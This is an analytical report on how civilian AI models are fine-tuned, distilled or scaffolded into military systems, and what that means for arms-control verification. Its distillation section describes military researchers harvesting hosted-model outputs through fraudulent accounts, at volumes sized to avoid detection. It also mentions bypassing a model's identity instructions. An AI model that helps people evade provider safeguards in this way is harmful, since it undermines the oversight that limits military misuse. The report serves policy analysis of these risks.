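# Converting civilian AI models into military systems, and what that means for arms control

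## What it means to convert a civilian AI model

Converting a civilian AI model means making a general-purpose model, built for commercial, scientific or personal use, part of a military system. Engineers can train the model further on military material, connect it to military data and tools, or reuse pieces of it inside a weapon. This matters for arms control because a treaty that limited military uses of AI while preserving civilian ones would have to distinguish between them, and no treaty in force does. A "prohibited" model or system is therefore one that a proposed or hypothetical agreement would forbid, and conversion is any process that turns a permitted model into a prohibited model or system.

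### Models, weights and the software around them

Most of these civilian systems are built on a foundation model, a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 Belfer Center report by a study group at Harvard, contrasts these models with older ones that engineers designed for a single job, such as recognising images or predicting stock prices. Its examples of foundation models are Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

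Developers train a civilian AI model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model processes vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and the training software adjusts the model until it predicts that data well. For a language model, this typically means predicting the next word. The result is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which make up the model. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies those files has the model.

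Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specialized data. It changes the weights, but it needs far less data than pre-training and costs far less. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI on the military uses of foundation models, gives the example of a model that may recognise objects in general after pre-training and could then be fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. A developer can also train a second, often smaller model on the outputs of the first, which is called distillation.

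Other adaptations leave the weights unchanged. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, documents, tools and a sequence of steps. A furniture retailer building a customer assistant might fine-tune a model on several thousand old exchanges between customers and staff, so that it answers in the right form and tone. The retailer would then add a scaffold that looks up current prices, checks whether a sofa is in stock and opens a return request when a customer asks for one. The starting point, or base model, could be the same one that a law firm, a hospital or an army uses. The army could adapt it by the same method, changing only the documents, the tools and the people asking the questions. Hickey makes the same point with a customer-support model that an intelligence service repurposes for analysis.

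How much of this the original developer can see depends on how it distributes the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company, which can monitor requests, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. Hickey notes that users can train away such a model's safety measures, and *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds that nobody can contain the model after its release. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, also describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.

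Hosted models can have military uses too. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models but have since dropped their bans, according to the Belfer Center, which expects smaller states to license commercial models that they could never afford to train. A company that hosts a model is at least in a position to know that it has a military customer, but there may be no company in that position when the model is open-weight.

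### Three degrees of military specialization

The term "military AI model" covers systems that have little in common. An assistant that answers questions about doctrine (an armed force's official teaching on how it fights) is a mild example. An army can make one by fine-tuning a chat model on its manuals or by giving the model the manuals to search. Either way, it is still a large language model on a server, and from outside it looks much like an AI assistant for a law firm.

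A system that supports intelligence and targeting takes more work to build. The Belfer Center describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets. It also describes Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched with Google in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in masses of battlefield data. Maven relied on convolutional neural networks, an established type of image-recognition model, so it shows what a targeting system does but not how easily a chatbot could be converted into one. Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP are closer to conversion in the sense used here. According to Hickey, both were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning in 2024. In systems like these, the model is one component alongside data feeds, displays and security controls, and much of the work is getting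 secret data to the model and its output to the right officer.

Software that steers a weapon, such as terminal guidance, which automatically steers a drone or missile in the last stretch of its flight, is different again. Hickey observes that drones use different machine-learning models from those of the leading AI companies, because a drone mostly has to solve problems of spatial navigation while an office assistant needs general analytical ability. A drone's model also has to be small, because the drone cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center and its size and weight limit the computing power it can carry. However, the aircraft, its camera and its test flights are physical, so somebody may observe them.

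Because these systems differ in size, cost and visibility, a claim that is true of one may be false of another. The claim that conversion needs only a little cheap fine-tuning is plausible for the doctrine assistant, but it omits the data and connections a targeting system needs and most of the engineering a drone needs. Similarly, watching large data centers might help inspectors detect the conversion of a large model, but not of one that fits on a circuit board. Much of the disagreement about whether conversion is easy comes from people having different systems in mind.

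### Why cost and visibility decide the strength of an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to permit civilian AI models and prohibit certain military ones. The agreement is strong only to the extent that converting a civilian model into a military one is expensive and easy to detect. If conversion takes years and leaves traces, the other side has time to notice and respond. If a small team could do it in days and produce a file that looks like any other, each state would have to treat its rival's civilian models as a military reserve, despite the agreement. Expense alone is weak protection against a government, which can usually pay. It helps more when the expensive steps are also slow and conspicuous.

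*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) supplies the standard vocabulary for this problem. Almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, so that fact alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. The paper separates two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply it is used across the civilian economy and the armed forces. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch a violation, through spying or intrusive inspections. Every inspection of a highly integrated technology risks exposing information about the other weapons and industries that use it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the record of arms control across modern weapons technologies strongly supports their theory.

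Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart, because the inspections that could distinguish them are the ones states have the most reason to refuse. Foundation models come close to this case. To establish what a model in a large data center is for, an inspector might need to see its training data, users and outputs, and the same building might serve banks, drug companies and a defense ministry.

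### Hickey's four points of ambiguity

Hickey uses these two properties to ask where in a foundation model's life the civilian and military paths become hard to separate. He looks at four points: the inputs to the model (data, algorithms and computing power), the capabilities the model has after training, the use cases of the system around it, and how companies and governments deploy it. These points overlap in time because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its release. The table gives his ratings and summarizes his reasons.

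| Point | Component | Distinguishability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low | Developers guard the details, and the weights fit in small files that are easy to move |
| Inputs | Data | Low | Pre-training data is general; fine-tuning data reveals more about purpose |
| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium | Chips serve many industries, but large concentrations are traceable |
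| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models become more general | Long-term planning is useful to a company and to a general staff |
| Capabilities | Domain knowledge | Falls as models improve in sensitive fields | Legitimate research and risky work can look alike |
| Capabilities | Uncertainty about abilities | Falls as uncertainty grows | Militaries test their applications in secret |
| Use cases | Software | Medium | Purpose depends on who the user is, which is hard to establish online |
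| Use cases | Information environment | Medium | Models make deception cheaper but also help analysts sift evidence |
| Use cases | Hardware | High | Military equipment is specialized, and outsiders can observe tests and deployments |
| Deployment | Specialization | Rises as civilian and military versions diverge | A drone model and an office assistant already differ |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls as civilian advances carry over to military use | Better research tools help weapons engineers too |

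The framework's unifying idea is convertibility cost, which Hickey defines as the difficulty of turning civilian capabilities into military ones. It includes research and development for the particular military application, combining the model with military hardware, testing in a military setting, and making the result compatible with existing defense systems. It also covers speed, because a slow conversion gives outsiders longer to notice, and it applies to unintended conversions as well as deliberate ones. A higher convertibility cost makes it easier to tell civilian AI from military AI. More general models have a lower convertibility cost because a model that already handles many kinds of problem needs less work to handle a new one.

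Hickey offers a ratio for the spillover. If an improvement of *x* percent in civilian capability brings an improvement of *y* percent in military capability, the conversion rate is *y*/*x*. A civilian gain of 20 percent that yields a military gain of 2 percent gives a rate of 0.1, and a rate close to 1 would mean that civilian progress improves military capability almost as much. The ratio is useful for thinking, but nobody can yet calculate it because there is no common scale for the two gains. The ratings in the table are Hickey's judgments, not measurements, and he gives no price for any item of convertibility cost.

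Some of those judgments are now out of date. In July 2024, Hickey judged the conversion rate to be low because armed forces had hardly begun to use foundation models, and was somewhat reassured that every company at the frontier was American. By the end of 2025, the Belfer Center could cite researchers at Xi'an Technological University who had used a foundation model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

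The "high" rating for hardware means only that an outsider can recognise a missile battery or an armed drone. Hickey concedes that it would be difficult to confirm which model is running inside, because operators can change software so easily. Parties to an agreement that relied on hardware could therefore limit weapons with some confidence while knowing rather little about the models in them. He accepts that trade-off because he thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on the models themselves, since developers keep making models more general.

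### What existing and proposed rules cover

No agreement in force defines a prohibited military model. The Belfer Center found no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping, non-binding principles. These include an American-led political declaration on responsible military use, which 58 countries had endorsed by November 2024. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes technology intended exclusively for military use.

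The closest thing to a definition describes lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific types of weapons, asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument on them. More than 70 states came to support that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group agreed to describe such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

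It is uncertain whether those words would cover a converted model. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The new wording is looser and depends on what the combination can do. Read literally, it might cover an analytical program somewhere in a network just because its output could feed an autonomous weapon. The same general-purpose model for sorting drone footage, with identical weights, might then count as part of a weapon system in one network and as office software in another.

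Binding rules are not close. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding limits (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), and the legal status of any eventual text remains open.

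Some proposed rules are upstream controls, which apply to the base model and govern who may train, hold, release or export it. They include the CFG proposal to tie the openness of a release to a risk assessment, and Hickey's suggestion of red lines against models with certain high-risk functions, such as the ability to copy themselves. Others are downstream controls, which apply to what someone does with the model afterwards. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, a rule that would apply whatever model was involved. The Belfer Center group wants legal requirements built into military systems from the design stage, along with testing standards and continued monitoring in service. Hickey prefers limits on weapons platforms, which are also downstream controls.

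Other proposals would make the rules easier to check without adding prohibitions. Hickey suggests that governments share the results of model tests, use satellites and sensors to watch for violations, and eventually let one another examine their models under a digital counterpart of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. He would start among allies, because a state whose model could track mobile nuclear launchers would have good reason to keep that result secret.

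## Fine-tuning a general model on military material

An assistant that answers questions about doctrine is the mildest and best-documented kind of military model. Since 2024 several teams have described how they built one, and a South Korean team has published its training time for each stage. Those figures can be used to estimate part of what Hickey calls convertibility cost, but only for this easiest kind of conversion.

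### From manuals to a tuned model

Fine-tuning starts with collecting documents. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) downloaded 8,119 publications from public websites of the US armed forces and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). They converted the files to text, cut them into passages and removed duplicates. They had a language model grade 15,000 passages for military usefulness and clean writing, trained a small model to predict those grades, and discarded the lowest-scoring 15 percent of the collection. That left about 107 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

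A model trained only on manuals is good at continuing a manual, which is little help to an officer with a question. Park and colleagues therefore also trained theirs on 255,000 pairs of questions and answers. At ten minutes each, one person would need about twenty years of full-time work to write that many, so the team generated them with Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Software gave Qwen3-30B one passage at a time, with instructions to pick a suitable type of question, write several questions and answer them from the passage. The passages came from the manuals and from ten years of official defense news, mostly American. Typical questions are about the six steps of a targeting process or the purpose of a NATO exercise.

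Training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights, and had three stages. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict the text of the manuals. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from the question-and-answer pairs. The last stage, preference tuning, used 19,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question; one was sound, and the other was fluent but flawed, perhaps because it left out an important condition. This stage made the model more likely to give sound answers.

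A network trained only on narrow material, such as military text, tends to lose other skills, so the team mixed in general text and ordinary chat examples at every stage. When they left the general examples out of supervised fine-tuning, the average score on general tests fell from 61.7 to 56.0, and the military multiple-choice score fell from 85.1 to 81.6 percent.

For the final test, the team made new questions from 1,200 passages it had kept out of all training. Other teams follow much the same sequence but differ in how carefully they separate the test from the training material.

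### Three military chat models

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) brought an early case to wide attention. Six Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built a chatbot called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for commanders, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and simulation training. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them.

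The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. They did not disclose whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in pre-training and doubted that they had achieved much. That comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning always uses far less data than pre-training. SALUTE's scores rose clearly with only two and a half times as many question-and-answer pairs. A better reason for doubt is that the researchers did not define performance, so nobody outside the project could tell what ChatBIT's scores meant.

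An American company, EdgeRunner AI, published a much fuller account in October 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025). The company tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that language models had generated from military documents and websites. It compared the tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest hosted models, on four tests of its own. Both models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer, and running each test at all three levels gave twelve comparisons.

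| Test | Questions | Errors compared with GPT-5, medium effort | Outcome at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer (± 14) | Tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more (± 22) | Tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more (± 56) | Tie, tie, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer (± 2) | Loss, win, win |

*The margins are one standard error for the tuned model. A win or a loss is a statistically significant difference from GPT-5 at the same effort setting.*

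EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. It also runs without a network connection. The company measured the underlying gpt-oss-20b at 95 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, which is slower than GPT-5 over the internet but fast enough for most conversations.

SALUTE is the most informative of the three because it reports scores from before and after training. The table also includes a version of Qwen3-8B that received no military training but could search a collection of military documents.

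| Model | Open-ended questions (0 to 100) | Multiple choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (the starting point) | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba's own chat version) | 55.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with document search | 60.4 | 80.9 |
| Salute-LLM (the finished model) | 64.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2 |

Military tuning closed a little more than half of the gap between Alibaba's chat version and GPT-5. Most of the gain came from training on the question-and-answer pairs. A version trained without continued pre-training on the manuals still scored 84.6 percent on multiple choice, so that step added less than two points.

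Salute-LLM also beat Qwen3-30B, which is almost four times its size but uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), models of this design perform about as well as ordinary ones with five times as many active weights. By that measure, Qwen3-30B is equivalent to an ordinary model of perhaps 15 billion weights, so the win is less impressive than the difference in total size suggests.

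### How far to trust the scores

EdgeRunner's paper has "military task parity with GPT-5" in its title, which is more than the results support. A tie means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. In the cyber test, the tuned model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but this still counted as a tie because 142 questions are too few to establish a difference. The 5,000-question test is much more precise, and there the tuned model was slightly better at two settings and worse at the third. The tuned model can fairly be described as close to GPT-5 on general military knowledge, but for medics and cyber operators, the evidence is compatible with a substantial disadvantage.

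FitzGerald and colleagues also express every military score as a percentage of GPT-5's errors and do not publish the absolute scores, so a reader cannot tell whether either model is right 60 or 95 percent of the time. Their main results omit gpt-oss-20b before tuning, so they do not show how much the 1.6 million records contributed. The company keeps the tests secret for national security reasons, although US military members and civil servants may ask to audit them. It removed test questions that closely matched training records, but it does not report keeping the test questions' source documents out of the training data, which the SALUTE team did with its passages.

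SALUTE reports differences larger than ordinary sampling error would explain. With 973 multiple-choice questions, chance could move a score of 86 percent by about two points either way, and the gain over Alibaba's chat version was almost nine points. The open-ended scores are harder to interpret because a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers against reference answers written by Qwen3-30B, which also wrote the answers used to train Salute-LLM. Some of the gain on these questions may therefore come from learning Qwen3-30B's writing style.

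Park and colleagues checked for this by having two people with defense experience grade 100 answers from each of three models. The models ranked in the same order, but Salute-LLM's lead over Qwen3-8B shrank from 9.3 points to 7.4. The improvement is probably real but somewhat smaller than 9.3 points.

Both teams had commercial reasons to want good results. EdgeRunner AI sells the system it tested. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, provided 96 percent of SALUTE's funding and employed three of its eight authors. Five practitioners from a defense company audited 400 of SALUTE's test questions and accepted all of them, though a question could fail one criterion and still pass.

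The comparison with document search also favors fine-tuning more than real use would. To avoid leaking answers, the team removed the passages behind the test questions from the searchable collection. An army would leave them in, so a soldier who asked about airfield rules would get the relevant rule. Even without those passages, document search produced more than half of Salute-LLM's gain on open-ended questions and about two-fifths of its gain on multiple choice, and it required no training. It was slower, taking 3.9 seconds per answer instead of 0.4.

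Some of the gain comes from more recent knowledge, which is useful but far from a new military capability. One test question concerned Secretary Hegseth's criticism of officers who protect a "blemish-free record". The untuned Qwen3-8B named Lloyd Austin, a previous defense secretary, as the official associated with the subject, and then wrote about leadership in general. Salute-LLM, which was trained on defense news from the right period, answered correctly.

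All these tests measure whether a model can explain public material, most of it American and in English, not whether it can plan an operation, interpret a radar track or give reliable advice when the enemy is trying to deceive it. The SALUTE team says it does not intend its model for real operations. The model's general abilities hardly changed. It averaged 64.7 on ordinary benchmarks, against 63.5 for Alibaba's chat version, but became somewhat worse at following detailed formatting instructions.

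GPT-5's scores create a problem for treaty drafters. OpenAI offers GPT-5 as a general-purpose product, yet it scored higher on military doctrine than the model that a defense company had paid to have specialized. A treaty that defined military models by their performance on such a test would prohibit GPT-5 before it prohibited the specialized model.

### Computing time and staff

SALUTE reports training on two or three B200s, which are Nvidia data-center chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price at $9.52 per GPU-hour for the week to 28 November 2026. At that price, the whole training run would cost less than a good laptop.

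| Stage | Military share of the material | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 107 of 117 million tokens | 4 | $38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, first round | 255,000 of 1.19 million examples | 80 | $762 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, second round | 255,000 of 355,000 examples | 22 | $209 |
| Preference tuning | 19,000 of 292,000 pairs | 60 | $571 |
| Total | | 166 | $1,580 |

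The four training runs, done one after another, took about 73 hours. Most of that time went to training on general examples that preserved the model's ordinary skills, so even the data the chips processed was largely civilian. An outsider probably could not detect a run this small.

How does this compare with the cost of making the base model? The comparison that follows is the author's own estimate, and neither team published one. A standard approximation for the computation in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights. The 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 36 trillion tokens as the pre-training data for every model in the family, including the one with 8 billion parameters:

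6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

SALUTE's GPU-hours can be converted to FLOP using its first stage, which processed 117 million tokens in roughly 4 GPU-hours. By the same formula, that stage took about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. If the later stages ran at a similar rate, all 166 GPU-hours came to about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.013 percent of the pre-training compute. The published hours are rounded and the later stages may have run faster or slower, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of seven for the share to reach 0.1 percent. At the same rate and price, pre-training would take 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost about $12 million. Alibaba paid for the pre-training and then published the weights.

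The $1,580 covers only the final, successful run. It excludes the computing time for generating the questions and answers with Qwen3-30B, the use of GPT-5 to filter the test, and all earlier experiments. Experiments can cost more than the final run. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, though most were shorter than the final one. Forty runs the size of SALUTE's would cost about $63,000, which is still only about half a percent of the estimated cost of pre-training.

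Those experiments were necessary because a badly chosen setting can ruin the result. One of the most sensitive settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. EdgeRunner's engineers compared two runs that differed only in learning rate, and the run with ten times the rate produced more than four times as many errors on the combat arms test. A competent machine-learning engineer knows to look for this problem, but an amateur with the same data and chips might conclude that fine-tuning does not work.

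None of the teams was large. ChatBIT's paper had six authors and SALUTE's had eight, five of them at universities. EdgeRunner's had twenty, all at the company. Their main skills were cleaning text, writing instructions for the models that generate the data, and running training across several chips. The SALUTE and EdgeRunner teams used existing software packages to run the training.

EdgeRunner used military experts mainly for testing. Three US Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience reviewed three of its tests, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth. The 1.6 million training records were too many to review by hand, so the company had another language model check them. A government could easily assemble a similar group of experts, so neither money nor staff is much of an obstacle to building a doctrine assistant from public text. Classified data, security approval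 and connection to military networks would cost extra.

The SALUTE group plans to release its models, data and code to researchers who apply for access and agree to use them only for research. These conditions offer some control over who receives the materials, but any later team that has them can skip most of the data preparation.

### Hosted models as teachers

Every example so far starts from weights that anyone can download. A military team can also distill a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's saved answers. Distillation itself is ordinary practice. Alibaba makes its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distilling the larger ones, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this takes less computation and works better than training the small models by trial and error.

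After reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Reuters reported in July 2026 that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Much of the evidence came from Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, who published his own findings in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026).

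The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted a tool that writes short summaries of software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarize code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The resulting model could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. According to Cheung, the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks, based on its number, that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

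This case shows a limit to the control a company gets from hosting its model. OpenAI could have refused the requests or closed the account while the researchers were collecting summaries. Once they had a training set, OpenAI had no further control over their work, and the finished model would never contact its servers. Anthropic adds that a distilled model may lack the safeguards of the original.

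Other cases are less directly tied to combat. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to generate training data for a text classifier, which they proposed using to monitor and moderate social media. A group at Xidian University, which worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers per question from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

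Cheung's references need checking before anyone relies on an individual case. For example, his note for the Claude classifier lists a paper about attacks on image-reading models in command systems. Reuters did verify the academic literature separately and found about two dozen more examples.

The most directly military examples in the Reuters report do not clearly involve American models. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone and help with navigation and targeting when communications fail. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. AsiaOne names no American teacher model in either case. Engineers routinely distill their own large models, and the headline about US models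 training Chinese defense systems describes the code summarizer much better than the drone model.

A military team that wants a doctrine assistant may have little to gain from copying a frontier model's reasoning, the step-by-step working by which the strongest models solve hard problems. EdgeRunner had a larger OpenAI model write out reasoning for its entire training set, and every model trained on that reasoning did worse than its counterpart trained without it. The engineers' explanation is that they were trying to add knowledge, for which plain questions and answers work best. Cheung argues that reasoning, which is expensive to develop, is the most valuable capability to acquire, and that may be true for planning or cyber operations.

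Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, takes a similarly modest view of distillation in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). He describes it as moving selected abilities into a cheaper, locally controlled model that remains weaker than the original.

This practice is hard for a company to stop. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and it monitors for violations. But in June 2026 it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. EdgeRunner assumes 25 requests a day from an ordinary office user in its cost estimates, so the average account's volume would have looked normal for an office worker.

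The alleged campaign was commercial, and a military project could be far smaller. At the same rate per account, about 220 accounts could have collected as many question-and-answer pairs as SALUTE used. A company that finds a network of 25,000 accounts might well overlook a network of only 220.

The published papers are also out of date. Cheung estimates that Chinese military journals publish work one to two years after it is done, which is why the teacher models in the papers date from 2023 and 2024. He regards the papers as showing the minimum that Chinese researchers can do now. That is a reasonable view of their technique, but the papers do not show that any of these models has entered service.

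### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military work

Chinese researchers need American models less now than they did when the ChatBIT team chose Llama 2. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are strong and open-weight, and a military institute can run them without foreign accounts. Xi'an Technological University, for example, used DeepSeek for its simulations.

Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyzes security threats, found that Chinese military media and PLA-affiliated researchers expect generative AI to improve intelligence collection and analysis and to support commanders' decisions. They also acknowledge risks, and the company judges that the PLA has probably recognized that general-purpose models have limitations for intelligence work. If it has, fine-tuning is an obvious way to address them.

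Cheung analyzed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement network over six months of 2025 and found that the military was making more use of contractors that claim to rely only on Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips (reported in Taipei Times, 2025). A contractor's claim in a bid is weak evidence of what it delivers. Still, a job as small as SALUTE's doesn't need many chips or the best ones, so restrictions on advanced chips would do little to prevent it.

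Most of the distillation for public security that Cheung found used Chinese models as teachers. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank large surveillance models to run on processors inside street cameras, and another of the group's institutes built tools for collecting intelligence and tracing cyberattacks. The Chinese teachers may themselves have been trained partly on the output of American models. When a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the models' normal instructions about their identity, Qwen-Max's responses identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. These responses are suggestive but do not prove deliberate copying, because any developer might accidentally collect some of the many chatbot transcripts on the internet.

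Tracing a military model back to its civilian source is difficult even when everyone involved publishes their work. Salute-LLM is a South Korean model built on a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and trained on data that includes American doctrine. GPT-5 selected its test questions. A rule that held the maker of the base model responsible for a conversion would make Alibaba responsible for Salute-LLM, although Alibaba had released Qwen3-8B for anyone to use and had no part in the project.

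## Adding tools, documents and agents without changing the model

Salute-LLM is a separate file with different weights from Alibaba's model. A team that adapts a model only through its scaffold creates no new model file, and the model inside the finished system can be identical to the public release because everything military about the system is in the software, documents and data around it.

### What the surrounding software does

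A language model takes in text, and often images, and uses its weights to produce text. Fine-tuning changes those weights, whereas a scaffold leaves them unchanged and controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output.

The simplest addition is a set of instructions, perhaps a page long, that the software places before every question. Document retrieval also adds relevant passages from a collection of documents. The software splits the collection into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the input. The model can then answer from a manual that was not in its training data.

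The model's instructions list the available tools, such as a database or a route planner, and the format for requesting them. When the model produces a request in that format, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a final answer. Only the scaffold operates the tools directly, so its permissions determine what the system can do. If the scaffold is allowed to dispatch vehicles, for example, a line of output that would be harmless text in another system might become a dispatch order.

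An agent is a model running in a loop like this with some freedom to choose its next step. Several agents can share one set of weights, because the software can run the same model repeatedly with different instructions and pass the results between the runs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a simple case. A China-based user drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system with Claude, told the same model to review it as a hostile expert, and used the criticism to improve the next draft.

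### From grocery deliveries to a brigade's fuel

A wholesaler might want help planning deliveries from a dozen depots to supermarkets, and an army brigade might want help moving fuel and ammunition. Both could download the same open-weight model and add the same five layers.

| Layer | Wholesaler | Brigade | What the layer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep costs down and chilled food cold; respect drivers' hours | Keep every battalion above three days of fuel; never send two convoys down one road | The goal and the constraints |
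| Documents | Supplier contracts, depot manuals | Supply regulations, the operation order | The facts behind the answers |
| Tools | Stock database, route planner, order form | Fuel and ammunition database, military map, convoy request form | What the system can look up and set in motion |
| Agents | One forecasts demand, one plans routes, one checks working-time rules | One estimates consumption, one drafts plans, one plays the enemy and looks for weak points | How thoroughly the system works through a problem |
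| Live data | Sales, traffic reports, truck positions | Unit positions, drone and satellite detections, intelligence reports | Whether the plan fits the current situation |

The brigade's instructions might take an afternoon to write. Its document collection is easy to load if the army already has the files in digital form, and the tools are ordinary business software with different contents. Live data is harder to connect, mainly because military feeds run on secret networks.

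Little in the first four rows looks like a weapon. The Belfer Center traces armies' use of supply-planning software to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to optimize the transport of personnel and supplies. The boundary between supply planning and targeting becomes hard to draw once the software receives live data. A planner that receives drone detections can report who is firing on a closed road, and an officer can ask it for ways to reopen the road. If a programmer then adds a tool for assigning artillery, the delivery planner becomes a targeting system without any change to the wholesaler's weights.

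Palantir, an American data company, has demonstrated a version of that last stage. NDTV, citing Wired, describes one demo in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. The company's demos also show chatbots helping to generate possible battlefield plans.

### How much the additions are worth

The best-known early estimate comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique they surveyed, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, they estimated how much more computing power training would have required to produce the same gain on a benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much computing power in training, and some to more than twenty times as much. They worked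 only from published results, and the models they covered are now several generations old.

In the small SALUTE tests of 2026, searching military documents raised the untuned Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score above that of the much larger Qwen3-30B, which had no documents to search. On open-ended questions, search closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models.

Both results come from models much less capable than today's best. Developers now train models to plan in steps, call tools and check their own work, so a scaffold that only prompts a model to do these things probably adds less than it did in 2023. Training cannot give a model this morning's fuel stocks or permission to send a convoy, so for current models, access to such data and permissions probably matters more than clever prompting.

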